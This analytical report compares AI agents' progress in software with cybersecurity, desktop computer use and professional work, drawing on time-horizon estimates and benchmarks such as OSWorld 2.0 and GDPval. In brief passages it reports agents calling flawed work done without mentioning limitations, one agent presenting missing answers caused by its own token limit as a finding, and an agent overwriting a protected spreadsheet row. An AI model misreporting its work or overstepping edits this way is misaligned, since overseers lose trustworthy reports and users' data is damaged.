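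With a slope that flat, a small improvement produces a large change in the horizon. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length has to reach 65% on them to double its horizon. At 0.08, it only has to reach 52%. Mertens and colleagues found that leading models' horizons on their tasks doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, faster than METR's figure for software. Over the same period, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. With a slope of 0.6, an improvement of that size would have meant a doubling about every 20 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

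Their survey does cover the occupations missing from METR's comparison, and software has no lead in it:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average human time per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
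| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computer tasks were longer than most, but length had too small an effect to explain much of the difference. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts in most job families. This is only limited evidence of general autonomy, because the models were not working as agents. Each received all the relevant information in one prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, without having to open a file, use a program or recover from its own mistake. The healthcare tasks also covered only the parts of the job that can be done in writing, and raters in one profession may be stricter than those in another.

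Together with METR's findings, these results suggest that software's lead is largest where a model has to act over many steps, which models practice during RL in coding environments. The similar progress across job families could come from better pretraining, so it doesn't show that practice on software helps an agent do a manager's job.

### New estimates for cybersecurity

Since 2025, researchers have re-estimated horizons most thoroughly in offensive cybersecurity, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made the first estimate by applying METR's method to five benchmarks. It found a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months, when METR's software horizon was well over ten times as long.

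Much of that gap may have come from how the human times were measured. Peters based many of them on hacking competitions, using the fastest team's time on each problem. In a later discussion, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's. METR uses the typical time of a skilled professional who succeeds, and if the fastest team needs only a tenth of that, the same agent's horizon will look ten times shorter.

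Later work measured tasks by the time professionals took. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security experts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens per task, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure and doesn't take it literally, because METR had so few very long tasks. By the central estimates, the software horizon is about four times as long as the cybersecurity horizon, though the token limit may account for some of the gap.

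The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks horizons for cyber tasks at 80% success instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks by the same measure. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the trend by a wide margin. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate horizons.

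Estimates of growth rates can also change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

Cybersecurity is closely related to software engineering, so these similar growth rates are weak evidence of transfer to distant fields. Exploiting a program requires reading code, running commands and responding to error messages, and METR's own suite contains cybersecurity tasks. Developers can also check automatically whether an attack succeeded. A similar result for bookkeeping or contract law would be much stronger evidence.

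Software horizons have kept rising. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week on METR's enlarged task suite, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had earlier warned that its old suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of the new tasks, which has little to do with software, models scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people. That result compares quality, so it can't be converted into a time horizon.

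### Lower levels and slower growth

Estimates of a horizon's length are generally less reliable than estimates of its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate.

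This robustness doesn't carry over to every domain. METR's software suite has results for individual tasks over a very wide range of lengths, so errors in estimating how long a few of them take people barely affect the trend. OSWorld's tasks mostly take a few minutes, and its estimated growth depends on an assumed slope. For screen-based work, the evidence for a large gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for the growth rate.

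Agents can have much shorter horizons in another domain than in software even if software gains transfer completely, as long as horizons in both domains grow at the same rate. If every gain in software carried over fully to law, an agent's two horizons would double together and the ratio between them would stay the same. The legal horizon might still be 50 times shorter, because legal documents are harder for the agent to interpret or because it lacks the client's files. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a delay of about two years, and a fourfold gap to a delay of eight months.

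Slower growth is stronger evidence against transfer. Suppose that software horizons double every four months and bookkeeping horizons every twelve. The ratio between them then grows fourfold every year, and each doubling in software has contributed at most a third of a doubling in bookkeeping, unless something else was making agents worse at bookkeeping. The true contribution could be far smaller, since better pretraining and direct practice on bookkeeping would also have helped. For the same reason, fast growth in bookkeeping wouldn't show that any transfer took place.

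In a discussion of Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's comparison, predicted that benchmarks that track economic output more closely would be harder by a constant factor, but that agents would improve on them at similar rates. Another participant had expected slower improvement. The cybersecurity results fit Kwa's prediction, as do those for screen-based work if the assumed slope is about right. Neither is a good test of it, because cybersecurity is so close to software and OSWorld's short tasks are very different from a full day of office work.

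A short horizon in a real law office wouldn't by itself show that law was the obstacle, because real jobs are messier than benchmark tasks in any field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. The projections are extrapolations, so projection error may explain part of the gap. But the gap is nearly as large as the one METR found between software and screen-based tasks, even though the work was AI research, much of which is programming.

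If agents' time horizons on screen-based work start to catch up with those on software, the gain may overstate how much the agents have improved. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for screen-based work were at the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in which Fithian found that longer software tasks are barely harder for AI. If the same is true of screen-based tasks, a small improvement in ability could lengthen the horizon considerably.

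## How well do agents operate graphical interfaces?

In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for screen-based work were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Agents have since learned to do most two-minute desktop tasks, and the best ones almost never miss a click on ordinary office documents. But they still fail most desktop tasks that would take a person an hour or two. Computer use is a good test of transfer because it combines planning, which an agent could have learned from code, with seeing and pointing, which it must learn elsewhere.

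### From screenshot to click

An agent operates a program by repeating a short loop:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot.
2. The model decides what to do next and locates the target, such as a button or a cell, in the image.
3. It replies with an action, which may be a click at a pair of coordinates or some keystrokes.
4. The harness performs the action and takes a new screenshot, from which the model can tell whether the action worked.

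Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates the loop with a small spreadsheet of office supplies that lacks a total for June. The model reads 130, 52 and 18 from the screenshot and adds them up. It clicks the empty cell at (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter. The next screenshot shows the new total, so the model ends the task. A grading program then checks that the saved file has 200 in that cell and that the other cells are unchanged.

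Coding practice could plausibly help a model choose its next action and notice when one has failed, because a coding agent does both when it plans an edit, runs the program and reads the error message. But a coding agent working in text doesn't have to read a number from an image or work out the screen coordinates of "the empty cell under 18". It also rarely has to act quickly, because a file usually stays the same while the model thinks. In a graphical interface, a pop-up can move between the screenshot and the click.

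OpenAI divided the training of its first computer-use agent, Operator, along similar lines. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator learned to read the screen and click accurately through supervised learning, in which a model imitates correct examples. It then learned to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events through RL. The training data included demonstrations by people solving tasks on a computer. Practice on code might replace some of the RL, but it provides no comparable examples of reading a screen and clicking.

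Operator also showed that a model can do much worse at a task when it has to use a graphical interface. OpenAI built Operator from GPT-4o, which succeeded 86% of the time at creating a Bitcoin wallet. Operator succeeded 10% of the time on a version of the task that OpenAI adapted for computer use. It retyped long keys from the screen, with mistakes, instead of copying and pasting them. It also made errors when editing code in ordinary text editors.

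### OSWorld's two-minute tasks

The best-known test of this loop is OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. The agent gets a virtual Linux desktop with common free programs and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or fill the background of an image with green. When the agent stops, a script checks only the final state of the machine. The agents in the original paper, *OSWorld* (2024), scored between 0.99% and 12.24%, compared with about 72% for people.

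By June 2026, Anthropic's leading models had scored 83.4% to 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7% (R&D World, 2026). OSWorld's developers released this corrected version of the benchmark in July 2025.

Beating the human score means less than it might seem to, partly because the people tested were college students, some of whom were probably learning unfamiliar programs as they went. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and it considered the instructions for many others ambiguous. The developers have also kept changing the tasks, so repairs to the benchmark may explain some of the rise from 12% to 85%, but they can't account for most of it.

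An agent can do much of OSWorld by programming. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. An agent that solves it this way gets full credit without operating the spreadsheet program. Because code can substitute for using the screen, better coding could have raised OSWorld scores without any improvement in using the screen.

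Agents can also score highly without a separate tool for running code. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces official results from August 2026 for models that had no such tool, with Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. These models could still have run code by typing commands into a terminal on the virtual desktop. Epoch AI saw earlier models install Python packages for spreadsheets even when their harness had no code tool.

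### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

In June 2026, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the same laboratory released a much harder successor, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 jobs take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first version. The jobs use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers built and control, including email, banking and team chat.

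In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and looks up employee details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive while it works and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another language model.

At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs. Each job has about 27 checks on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. Opus 4.8's partial score, which is the average weighted share of checks passed, was 54.8%. Three months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI labels this a partial score, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%.

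| Agent | Tasks | Every check passed | Partial score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset, August release | Not published with this score | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset, August release | Not published with this score | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset, August release | Not published with this score | 72.6% |

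Even the partial scores aren't fully comparable. OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, notes that the two releases differ in tasks and grading. The fairest comparison is therefore among the three models OpenAI lists on the same subset. Astra scored about 7 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.4 points more than Opus 5. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

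A partial score is weak evidence of how many jobs an agent finishes. If an agent passed each of 27 checks with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 only 25% of the time. At 54.8% per check, it would almost never finish a job. Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of the jobs, so the checks it passed must have been concentrated in some of them.

Results for other agents give some idea of Astra's completion rate. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, publishes the leaderboard *OSWorld 2.0*. There and in Steel.dev's list, agents with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 28% to 39% of the jobs. Astra probably completed about a third if the offline tasks are similar to the rest. The best entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in October 2026 was Opus 5, which completed 44.3% with a partial score of 77.7%. Another entry lists the same model with the same settings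 at 31.4% and 68.3%, without explaining the difference, which may be due to the two releases.

### A rough time horizon for computer use

METR's formula gives a time horizon of roughly 20 minutes for the launch score. This estimate treats every job as if it took the median of 96 minutes and assumes METR's usual slope of 0.6, so a success rate of 20.6% puts the horizon 2.25 doublings below 96 minutes. For Opus 4.6, an older model, METR's central estimate of the software horizon was about 12 hours, or about 36 times as long. That ratio is just below the range METR found in 2025, even though agents had by then mastered most of the two-minute tasks.

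The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The same calculation gives Opus 5 a horizon of 39 or 74 minutes, depending on which of Snorkel AI's entries one uses. The estimate also fits the results on shorter jobs badly. An agent with a 20-minute horizon should complete about half of all 20-minute jobs, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were somewhat weaker than Opus 4.8, completed only 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes.

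Length mattered, as none of the models Yuan and colleagues included in this analysis finished any job longer than 163 minutes. But some short jobs were hard for other reasons. Of the jobs that should take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that the five models tested had an average partial score below 30%. For example, one booking site has an advertisement that drifts across the page. A person can close it easily, but the agent clicks where the close button was in the last screenshot. Yuan and colleagues conclude that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

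### What goes wrong on long jobs

Most failures on OSWorld 2.0 happened because agents forgot requirements from the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. Few had much to do with clicking. In a purchasing job, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is busy with another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often carried on with their original plan. Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of any model's activity.

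These results count against the strongest version of general autonomy. Models should learn to track requirements and check their work from long coding tasks, which these models were already good at. If those habits had transferred fully, the agents' failures should have been mainly in reading the screen and using unfamiliar programs.

But software also makes good habits easier. A coding agent can quickly reread a file or rerun the tests, so it doesn't need to remember everything. An agent on a desktop has to go back through several windows to confirm a single figure, and Yuan and colleagues found that details from early in a job had often disappeared by the end. A better harness might fix some of this. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, because summaries of long sessions tended to lose details. If similar tools greatly improved results on OSWorld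 2.0, that would suggest that agents already had the necessary habits but lacked a reliable memory.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried in December 2026 to build a benchmark of office work in a web browser, but the leading models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each already scored 98%. The test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through the browser. It can't get a spreadsheet's contents from the page's code because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

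Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the lost points came from misread values, which caused between 48% and 100% of the losses in the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for most of the points the leading models lost. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found no fair way that separated the leading models.

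This test also gives partial credit, so 98% doesn't mean that agents completed 98% of the tasks perfectly. The tasks are much simpler to follow than those in OSWorld 2.0. The agent receives a short brief and the files it needs, and edits them in familiar programs without having to look for an old report in another system. The two results are compatible because leading agents can now operate ordinary programs accurately but may still be unreliable when they have to work out and keep track of what the job requires. They also remain poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 349 of 400 attempts where the agent finished but lost points, it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

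Artificial Analysis then gave the same tasks to models without a browser. They could run code on the files, view images and declare the job finished. The leading models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, and each attempt cost much less:

| Model | Browser | Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

The saving was larger on a set of longer banking tasks, where using code cost Terra about 80% less than using the browser. A script can read or change a whole column at once, while an agent in a browser may need several screenshots to see the whole column. So when an agent can reach the files directly, code is the better choice, even if the agent clicks almost perfectly.

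Working through code is not always safer than using the visible interface, though. In OSWorld 2.0, which Yuan and colleagues designed to test how agents use graphical interfaces, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, file operations and direct connections to programs. In the purchasing job, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying data and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between code and the visible interface. It kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

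### Coding skill or screen training?

Agents may have caught up on short screen tasks because they became better at coding or because developers trained them to use screens. Two OpenAI upgrades point mostly to screen training. The first row below comes from Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex*, and the second from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 and OSS Report's *GPT 5.4*.

| Upgrade | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OSWorld-Verified |
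|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.4% to 56.8% | 64.0% to 77.3% | 38.2% to 64.7% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 55.6% to 57.7% | 62.2% to 75.1% | 47.3% to 75.0% |

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects, barely moved. They should have risen noticeably if better coding had produced the gains on OSWorld. Terminal-Bench scores rose by about 13 points each time, so OpenAI may have improved a broader ability to work on a computer step by step, which SWE-Bench Pro measures poorly.

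Scores on WebArena don't fit that explanation well. WebArena has 812 tasks on working websites, including shops, forums and tools for managing online content. On a corrected version, GPT-5.2 scored 65.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 67.3%, a gain of about 2 points, compared with 28 points on OSWorld. A general improvement in computer use should have raised both scores, unless the models were already close to the highest score they could reach on WebArena.

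Part of the OSWorld gain came from a change in how a model was run rather than from training. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex and later 74.0% for the same model, after introducing a new setting for developers.

Developers disclose little about how they train models to use screens. The Operator system card names the methods and the kinds of data but gives no amounts. OpenAI's announcement of Astra mentions "targeted training for professional environments" without describing it. It does report scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a given element in a screenshot of professional software. Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two models, the score on DeepSWE, the benchmark of new software features, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. Practice on code seems unlikely to explain such a large gain in locating screen elements.

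A coding model's score on a graphical-interface test isn't good evidence of transfer either, because developers no longer train such models only to code. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as an agent for "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer", so it may well have trained the model to operate graphical interfaces. That training is more likely than coding training to explain the gains in reading screens and clicking, though either could explain the gains in planning and error correction.

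Public experiments in training models to operate graphical interfaces are small. In one cited by Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, Wang and colleagues found that adding training data from a second operating system improved a model's performance on the first, so some skill transfers between systems. But models trained on only one system did worse on the other than models trained on it directly.

*SKYRL-AGENT* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) used RL to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 32 tasks from OSWorld, with eight attempts at each task in every round. The model received a text description of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen, so it didn't have to interpret images, and it replied with Python commands that moved the mouse or typed. Its training scores rose steadily, but its validation score, which is meant to measure whether learning carries over to other tasks, barely changed.

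Poor vision can't explain that failure. Cao and colleagues thought the tasks were too hard for such a small model and that what it learned didn't generalise beyond the training environments. It had only 32 tasks to learn from, so it could have learned what worked on each one without learning much about using a computer. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a large company could achieve with thousands of tasks and a stronger model. When the same team trained a larger model only on software, its WebArena score rose from 15.8% to 17.0%.

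Cao and colleagues took their training tasks from the benchmark itself because they had no other data. Screen tasks are much harder to produce in bulk than coding tasks, which developers can extract automatically from public repositories. For OSWorld 2.0, a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, including the files and grading code. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model to propose tasks. It tended to invent unrealistic files, string together unrelated steps and leave loopholes in the grading, so they used its proposals only for ideas.

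## How well do agents do professional work outside software?

Leading agents score 98% on short office tasks in a browser, but the instructions specify what to put in each document, and clients pay professionals largely to work that out. Several recent tests use tasks written by working professionals, and the best published scores on them range from 11% to 83%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests define success.

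### Comparisons with a professional's work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. The agent receives a detailed brief and usually little else. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, the briefs average 337 words and three-quarters of the tasks come with one file or none. The average task takes a professional 6.7 hours.

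Experts then compare the model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 83%.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Because ties count as successes, two equally good workers would each score above 50%. Graders can also prefer the better of two flawed documents, so a win doesn't show that a manager could use the work unchanged. The detailed briefs also make the tasks easier. According to Finley and colleagues, OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out where to find the data and how to approach the task.

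Agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, although it also compares them with professionals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the original freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on six projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 38 projects (15.8%) for Claude Fable 5, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

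A better setup may explain some of the rise. In the later round, agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out.

Many of the projects require 3D models, video or sound, which probably helps explain why scores are much lower than on GDPval. In one project, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a dimensioned plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model and then made a picture with an image generator. The picture looks good, but it doesn't show the room in the model.

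The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the index can't provide a time horizon to compare with METR's figure for software. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that length hardly mattered for written office tasks. Agents take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some jobs that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

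### Completing a whole job

Other tests have no human entry to beat. They set out what a finished job must contain and check the agent's work against that.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals from those fields first carried out simulated client projects, planning the work, doing the research and writing the deliverables from scratch. This produced 33 "worlds", each with the files and software that a person on the project would have. Each of the 480 tasks is set in one of these worlds, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric. The best agent at launch, in January 2026, succeeded 24.0% of the time.

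*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tries to cover every field whose work happens mainly on a computer. It divides this work into 55 fields, using the US government's classification of occupations, and includes 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, usually over days or weeks. Each task runs on a virtual machine with the input files and the programs a professional would use. The agent can type commands, write code or click. A script then compares the agent's output files with a reference that the agent can't see.

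One group of tasks shows how this grading works. The agent has to plan the path of a machine tool that cuts a part from a block of material. The script simulates the cutting, and if the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the simulated surface matches the expert's:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

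If 80% of the surface is within 0.3 mm and all of it is within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. This adds 0.86 to the agent's partial-credit total but doesn't raise its pass rate, which counts only tasks with full marks.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, using OpenAI's Codex harness. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers, 22.7% in the middle tier and none in the hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader by late November 2026, with a pass rate of 45.9% and a partial-credit score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

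The near doubling is only a rough measure of progress, because the launch results cover 152 tasks and version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. Within version 1.1, Astra's pass rate was about 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and both models ran in Codex. On DeepSWE, the coding benchmark, Astra scored less than two points higher than Sol. Unless DeepSWE has become too easy to show the improvement, most of Astra's gain on professional tasks came from something other than better coding.

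### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI gave agents its employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, Ho tried this with his own job, and the models failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, then expanded the exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports and graded the work by the organisation's standards for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an agent.

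In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. In another task, Astra ran a small experiment on AI models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

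Hong and colleagues say the organisation would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The newer models Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard.

The average may understate what agents can do at Epoch AI, because the organisation removes tasks once a model can do them. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. The result also comes from one small research organisation, and much of its work is analysing AI.

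### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Grading | What counts | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, without knowing whose work is whose | Preferred to a professional's work, or tied | 47.6% at launch, 83% for GPT-5.4 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 2.5% at launch, 15.8% for Fable 5 |
| APEX-Agents | Rubric | Every criterion met | 24.0% at launch |
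| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24.0% at launch, 45.9% on version 1.1 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's standards for staff | Average share of criteria met | 65% in October 2026 |

An agent could produce identical work and score 65% by one of these rules and close to zero by another. DAYJOB makes it possible to see how much the rule matters, because Finley and colleagues scored the same attempts in several ways. Their benchmark has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, written by professionals. Each pairs a short request with a folder of files, many of them irrelevant. A typical rubric has about 50 criteria, and a model checks the finished work against them. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both fields by every rule:

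| Pass mark | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% |

Neither end of this range is clearly right. A good accountant might also miss one criterion in 50, so the strict rule probably makes agents look further from human performance than they are. But the criteria all count equally, so a lenient rule can pass work with a fatal mistake. In one finance task, the agent must say whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going to the client that day. A price entered in the wrong unit has overstated one holding by about $25.7 million. An agent that found the error but gave the wrong advice about when to release the reports could still meet 19 of the 20 criteria, or 95%.

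The choice of grader can matter almost as much. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It tuned the judge to match human graders' overall success rate for earlier models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but it often missed problems that show up only when someone operates the professional software, such as the bathroom picture that didn't come from the 3D model.

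DAYJOB also uses a model, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade the work. Judging whether a memo states the size of an overstatement, for example, is much easier than judging whether a client would accept an animation, so the inflation may be far smaller in DAYJOB. Sun and colleagues avoid most of this problem by grading 93% of their task types with ordinary code.

That choice affects which work gets into Agents' Last Exam. Sun and colleagues reject a task if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. For example, they would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept rebuilding an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. The test therefore covers subjects far beyond software, but it selects the tasks in each field that are most like software in how easily they can be checked.

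### Software and other fields in the same test

Tests that include both software and other work at least hold the harness and the grading roughly constant. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated a small software company with its own code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat, where language models played the agent's colleagues. They wrote 175 tasks for different roles in the company and graded them at checkpoints, mostly with code. The best agent at launch, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks:

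| Role | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project management | 28 | 36% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 30% |
| Human resources | 29 | 24% |
| Data science | 14 | 14% |
| Finance | 12 | 8% |
| Administration | 15 | 0% |

The administrative result is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each task would fail all 15 less than 1% of the time. The finance result is weaker evidence, since such an agent would complete at most one of 12 tasks about 8% of the time. The tested agent did slightly better at project management than at software engineering, so not all of the company's other work was harder for it.

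These results date from 2024, and the scores were low partly because much of the office work went through a web-based document suite that agents could barely operate. The leading agents now edit documents in a browser almost perfectly, so some of that gap has probably closed.

Agents' Last Exam reports more recent results by field, with the partial-credit scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged over several harnesses. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, where they scored roughly 55% to 85%. They scored 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get much more practice with tools in fields close to programming, which fits the idea that agents specialize in work where data is plentiful. This doesn't easily explain the high scores in agriculture, unless the tasks there are largely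 data analysis.

A few tasks can decide a field's score. Version 1.1 includes only two legal tasks and two in education and information. In one of the legal tasks, the agent calculates fees from a billing register under set rules, and its total is checked against the correct one. This is real legal-office work, but it tests very little of what a lawyer does. Kan and colleagues argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam should instead concentrate on the fields where advanced AI will matter most.

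Even with hundreds of tasks per field, these comparisons wouldn't show that agents are better at one field than another, because nobody has matched the tasks for difficulty. The best scores on the tests that Snorkel AI lists show how badly this can mislead:

| Snorkel AI's list | Kind of work | Best score |
|---|---|---:|
| Agentic Coding 2.0 | Software | 47.6% |
| SnorkelLegal | Law | 46.0% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Finance | 25.1% |
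| SWE-bench CLI | Software | 16.6% |

Agents score nearly three times as high in law as on one of the software tests, and about the same in law as on the other. Their scores on the two software tests are further apart than their scores in law and finance. A single agent's scores can also vary widely between tests. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but passed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux and can be attempted from the command line. Its pass rate on the whole exam was almost the same, so having to use graphical programs can't be the main reason it did so much worse there than on Terminal-Bench.

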